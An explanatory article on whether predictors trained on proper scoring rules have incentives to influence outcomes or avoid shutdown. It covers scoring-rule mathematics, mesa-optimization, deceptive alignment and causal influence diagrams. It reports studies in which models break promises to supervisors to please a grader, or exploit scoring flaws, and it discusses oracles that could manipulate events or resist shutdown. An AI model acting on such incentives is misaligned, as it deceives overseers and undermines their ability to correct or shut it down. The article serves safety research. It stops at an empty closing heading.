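# Shutdown and Influence Incentives Created by Training Predictors on Proper Scoring Rules

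## Predictors, proper scoring rules and the claim that prediction has no goal

A predictor is a system that answers questions only with probabilities. Examples include a weather model and a language model in the first stage of its training, when it only assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Developers train many predictors on a scoring rule, a formula that scores the stated probability against what then happened. Predictors have a reputation in AI safety as the harmless kind of AI, because a system that only answers questions seems to have no reason to influence events or resist being switched off.

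The claim that prediction has no goal is easiest to examine when a forecast has consequences. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, a rush of withdrawals by worried depositors. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own money, so a high number can help to cause the run and a low one can help to prevent it. In the paper's version, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate once readers had reacted. The system has no account at the bank and only states a number. The question is what it could gain from one outcome over the other, or from still being switched on when the result comes in.

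### The claim that a predictor has no stake

A predictor is usually thought to have nothing to gain from influencing the world or resisting shutdown. This is the idea behind "Oracle AI", an older name for a system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own, and so could be safer than an agent while remaining useful. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, compared such a system to a weather-forecasting model, which "doesn't care what the weather is". Bengio agreed that this idea had been central to how he presented his work, and said that predictors without hidden goals could serve as safe oracles. Fortune (2026) reported his view that systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, mislead their users or resist shutdown, and that a model with no goals would be far less prone to manipulation and deception.

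*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which lays out a research plan for a non-agentic AI, argues that prediction has no goal. It defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program fits this definition because it prefers winning to losing, but the paper argues that a classifier trained on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer does not, because that objective follows from simply making observations and favours no class over another. The paper also argues that if every query has exactly one correct probability, and training drives the system towards it, the system cannot select another answer for the sake of its effects. It concedes that a real network only approximates the optimum and treats the resulting errors as a research problem.

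LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since made the claim more formal. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a system with no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes forecasting an action's consequences from choosing an output in order to cause them. An honest predictor can forecast the consequences even when the action is releasing its own answer.

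LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also gives a counterexample to the simplest form of the claim. A footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to predict the result can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. LawZero addresses this by requiring that the effects of the system's answers never feed back into the training signal. Its case for safety therefore relies on more than the fact that the system only predicts. Whether that fact makes the system any safer without the extra requirement depends on what the score favours, which takes some mathematics to work out.

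### Proper scoring rules

Scoring rules come from meteorology, where they were meant to stop forecasters from gaming the way their forecasts were scored. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, noted that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Those who did so were "hedging" or "playing the system", and ended up forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. Brier wanted a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and proposed one for forecasts stated as probabilities. In 1956, John McCarthy treated the problem as one of payment. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and the payoff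 rule has to make him report the probabilities he actually holds.

The modern definition states that requirement as an inequality. Let *q* be the probability distribution that the forecaster actually holds over the possible outcomes, and *p* the distribution the forecaster reports. Write S(p, i) for the score when the report is *p* and outcome *i* occurs. The forecaster's expected score is the average over outcomes, weighted by *q*:

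S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i)

The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every *p* and *q*, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when *p* = *q*, so that every dishonest report has a lower expected score. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), traces the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the general idea at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

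Authors use different sign conventions for scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty to minimise, and note that "loss function" would then be the better name. Below, a score is a number that training raises, and a loss is its negative.

Brier's rule is the simplest to check by hand. For a yes-or-no question such as rain tomorrow, let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let *p* be the reported probability of rain. The Brier loss, also called the quadratic loss, is (p − y)². A forecaster who holds that rain has probability *q* expects a loss of

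q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report *p* appears only in the squared term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the loss that even an honest forecaster must expect because the weather is uncertain.

The logarithmic score is ln *p* if it rains and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Its expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), whose only solution is again *p* = *q*. This rule penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, since a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

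The following table shows the expected score of each report for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3. For comparison, it includes the absolute error, |p − y|, which is not proper, although it looks like a reasonable measure.

| Reported chance of rain | Expected absolute error (lower is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
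|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.22 | −0.639 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

Under the absolute error, the best report is zero, even though the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. Under both proper rules, the best report is 0.3. Brier's paper contains almost the same example. It rains on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart gives the same forecast each time. A forecast of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.42, and a forecast of 0.2 gives 0.44. These losses are twice the figures in the table because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

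Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. The outcomes are the possible next tokens, the words or pieces of words from which the model builds text. If the model gave probability 0.25 to the token that came next, the loss is −ln 0.25, about 1.39; at probability 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over a vast body of text. A language model in this first stage is thus a predictor trained on a strictly proper scoring rule, though its probabilities concern how a text continues, not whether a statement in the text is true. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward the model for answers that people rate highly, and the guarantee that comes with a proper scoring rule does not extend to them.

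### Rescaling and shifting a score

Multiplying a proper score S by a positive number *a* and adding a constant *b* gives another proper score. The expected value of the new score is a·S(p, q) + b for every report, so whichever report was best before is still best. A forecaster should therefore report the same probability whether paid in cents or dollars, and with or without a flat fee on top. The constant doesn't affect the best report here, but it will matter later, once a question can go unscored.

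Waghmare and Ziegel count two scoring rules as equivalent even when they differ by a term that depends on the outcome, so long as it does not depend on the report. Suppose the forecaster receives a bonus of five points whenever it rains. With a 0.3 chance of rain, the bonus adds 1.5 points to the expected score of every report, so 0.3 remains the best report. Multiplying the score by a factor that depends on the outcome, however, can change the best report. If the logarithmic score counts double when it rains, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is q does best to report 2q/(1 + q), which is about 0.46 when q is 0.3. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this kind of unequal weighting as its example of a classifier that has a preference.

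The rain bonus is a problem for the claim that a predictor scored by a proper rule has no stake in what happens. A forecaster who gets five extra points per rainy day has a stake in rain, yet the scoring rule is still strictly proper. Propriety guarantees that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but it doesn't limit how much the score depends on the weather. The ordinary Brier loss has a milder dependence of this kind, because an honest forecaster expects to lose q(1 − q) on an event with probability q. That is 0.21 when the probability is 0.3 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01. The expected loss is the same at 0.01 and 0.99, so the rule doesn't favor rain over dry weather, but predictable weather scores better than unpredictable weather. None of this is dangerous with a weather forecaster, who can't affect the weather.

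### The assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event

The fourth assumption in McCarthy's 1956 paper is that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and observes that most later work on scoring rules also makes it, usually without saying so. In the formulas above, *q* stays fixed as the forecaster varies *p* because of this assumption.

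The assumption is very safe for tomorrow's rain, but it fails for many other questions. Boeken and colleagues mention a forecast of heavy traffic that sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose measures that keep cases down. The newspaper's bank is another example. A forecast is called performative if it changes the probability of the event it is about. When *q* changes with *p* in this way, the inequality that defines propriety no longer determines which report will score best, and the forecaster can also affect the leftover term.

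The argument from uniqueness depends on the same assumption. In the newspaper example, three different forecasts would each be correct once published, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* plans guardrails for queries that allow more than one output, but the case it names is a query with inconsistent conditions, which is a different problem from the newspaper's. The weather-model comparison has a similar weakness, since its persuasiveness depends at least as much on the fact that forecasts cannot alter the weather as on the model itself.

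### Episodes, interruptions and incentives

The other half of the opening question, about staying switched on, requires two definitions. An episode runs from when a question is asked to when the forecast is scored. If the newspaper asks on Monday whether the bank will suffer a run by Friday, the episode ends when the forecast is scored on Friday. An interruption is an act by the operator that ends the episode, or the predictor's operation altogether, before the forecast is scored. If the newspaper's engineers shut the system down on Wednesday, the forecast is never scored. Whether this counts as better or worse than continuing depends on the score the forecast would have received on Friday and on what number, if any, the training process records instead.

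In the theory of scoring rules, an "incentive" is a comparison between expected scores. The word can mislead because in everyday use it suggests someone who wants something. When Gneiting and Raftery write that a forecaster has no incentive to report anything but the truth, they mean that a forecaster who believes q maximizes the expected score only by reporting q: S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), with equality only when p = q. Similarly, a predictor has an influence incentive when it would score better by changing the outcome through its answer, and an incentive to avoid interruption when it would score better if the episode ran to its end. Both incentives are facts about the score and the situation, and they can exist whether or not the predictor notices them, just as a tax code can contain an incentive to marry in December that no couple has noticed.

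A predictor's incentives and desires can therefore differ. LawZero deliberately uses "care" in a minimal sense, in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. A predictor could face a large influence incentive and not care in this sense, because nothing in its training made its answers depend on their effects. It could also keep responding to an incentive from training after scoring has stopped. The incentive can be calculated, but whether the trained network acts on it depends on what training does to the network.

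## In what sense a training loss is an objective of the trained model

A developer who says that a network "minimizes its loss" may mean that training used the loss to choose this network over others, that the trained network behaves as if it were maximizing its score, or that the network contains a representation of the score and plans its answers to raise it. People easily confuse these claims, but they lead to different expectations about the newspaper's bank forecaster.

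The claim about selection holds for every trained network. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so it produces a network that scored well on its training cases. This is relevant to influence only if the network's answers could change the outcomes in some of those cases, since otherwise influence could not have raised its score. It is relevant to shutdown only if interruptions during training changed the scores. The essay *two notions of a goal* calls a goal that plays this role in training a success metric, as opposed to a target state that a system uses in acting. After training ends, a target state can still guide the system's actions, but the success metric no longer shapes the system unless it keeps learning while in use.

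The claim about behavior goes further, since it covers situations that training never included. A forecaster that behaves as if it were maximizing Friday's score will tend to give numbers that make the bank's fate more predictable. If its answers can affect whether the engineers shut it down on Wednesday, it will tend to give the answers that lead to the outcome with the better score. A habit could produce this behavior without the network calculating anything about scores.

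A network that represents its score and plans for it can also find ways to raise that score that are unlike anything in training. Such a forecaster could work out which answers would persuade its engineers to leave it running, even if no engineer had ever interrupted it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a network. The behavioral objective is the one an ideal observer would infer from what the network does. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the network itself uses to search among possible outputs, and a network that does no such search has none. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would, even though the cap itself does no searching.

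### The argument from loss to objective

An argument that a predictor will pursue its score depends on four claims. The first is that training selects networks that score well. The second is that such a network will also act as if it maximizes the score in new situations. The third is that a capable enough network does this by representing the score and planning to maximize it. The fourth is that a planner with this goal has reason to influence outcomes and to stay switched on.

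Training selects for high scores, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied a high score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things do equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would go to the furniture instead of the doors.

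In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) defend inferring a model's behavior from what its training selected for. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because a network with frozen parameters receives no reward once people are using it. But they expect the network to act as if it were optimizing its training reward, so that reward can still be used to predict what it does, whether or not it corresponds to anything inside the machine. They accept that this approach can miss the failures of an imperfect system, such as those caused by limited computation or by inputs designed to fool it.

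Whether a trained system acts as if its answers affect the outcome depends on how it was trained. When the correct answers in the training data are independent of the system's own answers, Everitt and colleagues expect the system to keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even after they start to have one. They see a problem with a stock-price predictor trained on prices recorded after people have traded on its forecasts. If traders trust it enough, a forecast that a share will be worthless in a week could bankrupt the company and earn full reward.

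In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) objects that selecting for something does not in general produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who often decide not to have children. This example shows that selection can fail to produce such a system, but not how often that happens in machine learning.

Turner mainly disputes the inference that training with reward produces a network that pursues reward for its own sake. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. When a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations about trash that were running at the time. It would strengthen computations about the reward button only if the robot already had some. An early network might stumble on thoughts about reward, but Turner asks why it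 wouldn't just as well stumble on thoughts about the color of the walls. The argument applies to reinforcement learning methods that adjust behavior directly from rewards, without a learned model of the world. Turner adds that loss signals similarly reshape a network without necessarily giving it a goal.

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, disagreed. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favor pursuing reward. He thought training would produce a system that pursues the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes replied that a network might acquire the task as its goal from early examples, and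 that other pressures in training could preserve that goal even if a reward-focused policy scored slightly higher. Some of the dispute is about wording. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimization, thought that paper already treated training as the reinforcement of existing computations, whether or not one calls reward an "objective".

Christiano's condition is extreme for a robot or a chatbot, but a proper scoring rule comes close to meeting it when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. The honest report then has the highest expected score, so a network that planned for its score would get no higher expected score than one that reported its estimate. The disagreement therefore matters less for a predictor trained on past events than for a network trained on human approval, where a flattering answer can win more approval than a good one.

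*Simulators* (janus, 2022) argues that an agent that valued predicting text correctly should be expected to make the text easier to predict, improve itself, and prevent people from shutting it down. But janus would be very surprised to see this behavior in GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, when trained only on next-token prediction. During that training nobody samples GPT's output and scores the consequences, so nothing in training would lead it to form preferences about them.

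The network can still simulate a character who resists shutdown. In janus's view, a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and would simulate one who accepts shutdown just as readily. An operator who let the resisting character control real equipment would have a problem, but it would not come from any goal the predictor has of improving its score. The argument assumes that the network has learned the prediction task faithfully, and it applies only to the predictive stage of training.

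### Policies with the same training loss

Even if the forecaster behaves as if it were maximizing something, the training data may not determine what that is. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a predictor, which they call an oracle, trained on historical data that contains no examples of its answers changing an outcome. Two policies that differ only in how they treat such effects therefore have the same training loss, but they behave differently once people act on the answers.

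Policies can differ in which world they predict. A factual oracle predicts the world that includes its own answer, and a counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which its answer has no influence, for instance because nobody reads it. Both give the same forecasts about last year's banks. When the newspaper asks for a forecast, the factual oracle reports one of the three probabilities that would still be right after readers react, while the counterfactual oracle reports the probability of a run if its forecast stays unpublished.

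Rubi and Johannes warn that predicting an imaginary world is safe only to the extent that the oracle ignores the effects of its answers. They compare the oracle to someone debating whether Harry Potter could beat Superman, who may pick a side to impress friends.

Policies can also differ in how many questions they take into account. A myopic oracle treats each question in isolation, while a non-myopic one considers how an answer affects later questions. A non-myopic oracle's incentives around shutdown depend on whether it minimizes total inaccuracy or maximizes total accuracy. Suppose every forecast has a loss of 0.2, and accuracy is one minus the loss. After 100 questions, total inaccuracy is 20 and total accuracy is 80. If the operator stops the oracle after ten questions, the totals are 2 and 8. An oracle that minimizes total inaccuracy therefore does better if it is stopped, while one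 that maximizes total accuracy does better if it continues, ideally answering many easy questions quickly. Historical data in which answers never affect later questions cannot distinguish between the two. Rubi and Johannes think myopia may well be the default for many training procedures, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

Even two myopic oracles can have different objectives. An honest oracle reports the probability it has estimated, while a score-maximizing oracle reports whichever number has the highest expected score. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 80% would make the event's probability 80%, and publishing a forecast of 30% would make it 30%. The expected logarithmic score is about −0.50 for the 80% forecast and −0.61 for the 30% forecast, so the score-maximizing oracle reports 80%. Either forecast would be accurate, so the honest oracle needs some other rule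 to choose between them.

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honesty. Both policies must estimate probabilities, but the score-maximizing one must also do a calculation that never changes its answer in training. If training favors simpler networks, it should tend to leave this calculation out. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what counts as simple for a neural network, and it doesn't settle which of the two accurate forecasts an honest oracle would give.

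A predictor could thus come to influence outcomes even if no developer trained it on the effects of its answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Rubi Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of generalization from historical data as one of four routes to such influence. Another is selection outside gradient descent, as when economic competition favors the predictors that score best. Developers might also build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients. Finally, a network might run its own search and choose among forecasts by their expected score.

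### A learned inner optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. To qualify, it must look through possible outputs or plans for ones that rate highly by an objective represented inside it. They expect training to produce such networks when tasks are too varied for fixed rules, and they give a toy model of why. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can supply, *N* the number of different tasks, and *x* the amount of search the finished network does on each task. Building a network capable of that much search uses up f(x) of the training, and the rest goes into rules for the individual tasks. Each task then receives

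(P − f(x))/N + x

Training that maximizes this quantity will produce more search as *N* grows, because it must spread its rules over more tasks, while the network can apply all of its search to the current task. If P = 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², the best *x* with 10 tasks is 5, out of a total of 102.5 per task. With 50 tasks, the best *x* is 25, out of a total of 32.5, so search makes up most of the total.

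Two other considerations favor a search procedure. It is a compact substitute for a long list of rules, and a model trained on human writing may need to be able to plan in order to predict people who make plans. On the other hand, developers have usually used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favors ready-made rules. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that lowers the loss only once most of it is in place.

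A designer can calculate an influence incentive in the loss before training and remove it by changing the scoring. A learned objective, or mesa-objective, belongs to one particular trained network and can't be determined from the loss alone. A forecaster trained only on past events faces no influence incentive in training, but it might still have learned an objective such as keeping its lifetime record accurate, which it could serve by influencing banks or by staying switched on.

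Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for matching the mesa-objective to the loss, and "outer alignment" for matching the loss to the developers' intentions. Choosing a proper scoring rule helps with outer alignment, but it doesn't protect against deceptive alignment, the case that worries them most. A deceptively aligned network has some other objective and scores well in training only as a means to it, so such a forecaster could look perfectly honest under any proper rule.

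### Evidence from trained models

Recent evidence on whether models pursue their training signal comes from reinforcement learning, where a grader rewards the model's own outputs. This is hard to measure because a model that tracks the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

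They ran the test on checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise in 40% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and in 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the effect of the grader's preference grew over o3's training run, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change. That makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were merely more suggestible. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points. In the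 same comparison, Kimi K2.5's shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further end.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. In seven of eight environments, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average rate at which models exploited flaws in a task's scoring. However, reasoning about reward can increase without more cheating. OpenAI found that explicit reasoning about reward increased during o3's training, while successful cheating in the training environments stayed very low.

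These results count against the idea that training on reward produces only task habits. Turner had allowed for something like them, noting that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-focused computations and that the essay had not analyzed models that start as pretrained language models. The results are much weaker evidence about a predictor trained only on past events. In o3's training, a good guess about the grader could earn reward that doing the task as intended would not. A network that assigns probabilities to recorded outcomes under a proper rule has no such gain available. But if a developer uses reinforcement learning to turn a language model into a forecaster, the o3 results apply to it far more directly.

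## Reading incentives off a causal influence diagram

A developer can often work out before training whether a forecaster could gain by influencing the outcome it forecasts. This depends on which parts of the forecaster's situation can affect which others, and a causal influence diagram shows these relationships. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better choices. AI safety researchers assume that a system chooses well and use the diagrams to work out what it would gain from controlling. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts that they have applied such models to systems that tamper with their own reward, recommenders that polarize their users, and deception.

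### Nodes and arrows

The diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for what the system chooses, which for a predictor is the probability it reports. Utility nodes, often diamonds, stand for what the system is supposed to maximize, here its score. Chance nodes, usually circles, stand for everything else, such as whether depositors withdraw their money.

An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first from outside could change the second directly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm can lead the security company to call, so arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. Setting off the alarm by hand might lead to a call but wouldn't cause a burglary,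 so there is no arrow from alarm to burglar. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect that an arrow would only allow.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line. It means that the system can observe the node where the arrow starts when it makes the decision. If a link runs from the bank's accounts to the forecast, the forecaster can base its number on the accounts.

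*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that in an ordinary influence diagram, only the effects of decisions have to be causal. In a causal influence diagram, every arrow is causal, so a modeller can also ask what would happen if someone changed any other node. The diagram contains no numbers, so to calculate an expected score, the modeller has to supply the probability of each outcome given its causes. Many different sets of probabilities fit the same diagram.

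### Value of control

The value of control of a variable is how much the system's best achievable expected utility would rise if it could also choose that variable's value. Decision analysts describe it as the most one should pay a wizard to control the variable. Carey gives the example of a player who wins one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed. Without seeing the coin, the player wins half a point on average. If the player could set the coin to heads and then guess heads, they would win a full point, so the value of control is 0.5. A forecaster who thinks a bank run has a probability of 0.3 expects a Brier loss of 0.21. If it could decide whether the run happened, its loss would be zero, so control of the run is worth 0.21.

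*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a criterion for telling from the diagram alone whether a variable can have positive value of control. There must be a directed path from the variable to the utility node. If that path passes through the decision, its information link into the decision must be one that could help the system decide.

The blog post *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates this with Mr Jones, who wants green grass and is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. He would gain from controlling the weather, which affects the grass, and from making the forecast more accurate, because he uses it to decide. He can see whether his newspaper has arrived, but he would gain nothing from controlling that, because it is unrelated to how much water the grass needs.

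Mr Jones can't control the weather. Value of control measures what a system would gain from controlling a variable if it could, so it is a poor guide to what the system will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent resigning immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen.

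### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* therefore introduces a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, for variables that a system can affect and would gain by affecting. A variable meets the criterion if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility node. The utility node itself also qualifies, as the end of such a path.

The definition behind this criterion uses a thought experiment with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, X, and the other affects it in every other way. Start with both copies set to the best decision, which gives utility U. Then switch only the first copy to some alternative decision *d*. X now takes the value it would have had under *d*, written X_d, while everything that doesn't depend on X stays the same. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). There is an instrumental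 control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

in at least one situation that the system could face, where both averages take into account what the system can see.

This shows why the path needs both halves. If no path leads from the decision to X, switching the first copy doesn't change X. If no path leads from X to the utility node, X may change but the utility doesn't. In both cases, the two sides are equal.

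Carey and colleagues illustrate the first half with a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there can be an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so there is no incentive to control illness. For the second half, suppose an alarming bank forecast sells more newspapers, but sales don't affect the forecaster's score. The forecaster affects sales without having any incentive to do so. A system can thus do a great deal of harm or good through side effects on which it has no instrumental control incentive.

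The criterion is sound, meaning that no choice of probabilities can produce the incentive without such a path. It is also complete, meaning that some choice of probabilities produces the incentive whenever such a path exists. For example, suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and the utility equals the last value. The best decision is then 1, and changing X to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

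### Two predictors

Everitt and colleagues' paper on AI safety frameworks has one diagram for supervised learning, where the system's answers don't affect which answers are correct, and another for a system whose answers can become self-fulfilling prophecies. For the newspaper's bank forecaster, each diagram needs four nodes: the question (including the bank's accounts), the forecast, the outcome (run or no run) and the score. The only difference is that the second diagram has an arrow from the forecast to the outcome.

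| Arrow | What it means | Trained on past bank records | Scored after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to forecast (dotted) | The system sees the question before it answers | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast to score | The score depends on the reported number | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome to score | The score depends on whether there was a run | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast to outcome | The reported number can help to cause or prevent a run | No | Yes |

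A fuller diagram would include the bank's financial health, which affects both its accounts and the chance of a run, but adding it would not change the result.

The first forecaster is trained on banks whose outcomes were settled before it made any forecast. Because an arrow leads from the outcome to the score, controlling the outcome would be valuable to the forecaster. But no arrow leads from its forecast to the outcome, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the outcome. The only such incentive in the diagram is on the score, which the forecaster can raise only by making better forecasts.

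For the second forecaster, the extra arrow completes a path from forecast to outcome to score. Take the earlier example in which a published forecast of 80% or 30% makes itself accurate, and suppose that the newspaper will print no other number. The better report was 80%, with an expected logarithmic score of about −0.50. To apply the two-copies definition, keep 80% as the number that determines the score, but let readers react as if they had seen 30%. The probability of a run is then 0.3, and the expected score is

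0.3 ln 0.8 + 0.7 ln 0.2 ≈ −1.19

The two scores differ, so the second forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on the outcome. Doing the same with the first forecaster leaves its score unchanged, because its answers never affected the banks in its records. The definition requires only that the scores differ. The outcome that would earn the second forecaster a better score depends on the scoring rule and on how readers react.

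If the newspaper later publishes the first forecaster's answers, its forecasts start to affect outcomes. But as long as those outcomes are not used in its training, the path from its forecasts through outcomes to its training score remains incomplete. Developers can also break the path on purpose. A counterfactual oracle, for example, is scored only on answers that nobody reads. A modeller can treat shutdown in the same way by adding a node for whether the operator interrupts the forecaster before Friday.

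### Where the method can mislead

The diagram has no numbers, so it can show that an incentive is possible but not that it is present or strong. A forecast that moves the chance of a run from 30% to 30.1% has the same arrow as one that moves it from 30% to 80%. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues accept that their graphical definitions can overestimate incentives for this reason. They expect nearly all choices of probabilities to produce an incentive wherever the graph permits one, by analogy with a known result about statistical dependence. Even if they are right, the incentive could be too small to matter.

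Overestimating an incentive is safer than missing one. If a modeller leaves out an arrow that belongs in the diagram, the criterion can wrongly imply that a system has no incentive. For example, the newspaper might draw no arrow from forecast to outcome because it believes that nobody sees the forecast before Friday, when in fact one of its editors passes the forecast to a trader.

Mistakes in a causal influence diagram can be hard to spot. *Agent Incentives* analyzed a content recommender that might push users towards extreme opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. It proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the diagram, no path led from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so there was no instrumental control incentive on them. But Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering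 Agents*, noticed that this result depended on where the click model came from. If developers fitted it to past data on how users behaved after seeing recommendations, the predicted clicks would already reflect the way recommendations change people. The recommender could then learn to exploit that influence, even though the diagram would be unchanged. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the graphical analysis is reliable only when the rules governing the chance and utility nodes don't depend on how other parts of the system work.

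A related problem arises when a predictor is part of a larger system. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic is scored only on accuracy. Paul Christiano pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram, with the critic as the only decision-maker, shows no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or on the reward. Yet the actor and critic together clearly steer towards reward. Kenton and colleagues get the right answer by drawing the pair as a single agent. So a diagram that shows no control incentive for a predictor doesn't rule one out for a larger system that uses its predictions to choose actions.

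The theorems also cover only one decision. A forecaster that answers every day makes many, and Monday's forecast might affect Tuesday's question. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds. A modeller can hold the other decisions fixed, although they might adapt, or can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then the analysis doesn't show which answer carries the incentive. The theory for several decisions is still incomplete. Even for the simpler question of which observations are useful, Carey reports a complete criterion only for systems that never forget anything they still need.

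Finally, the definitions assume an optimal policy. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues call this assumption almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that behavior approaches as intelligence increases. They add that incentives often depend as much on what a system believes as on the facts. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a similar point. It classes this kind of analysis as descriptive, because an incentive outside a system's decision problem doesn't affect its behavior.

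### A causal test for agency

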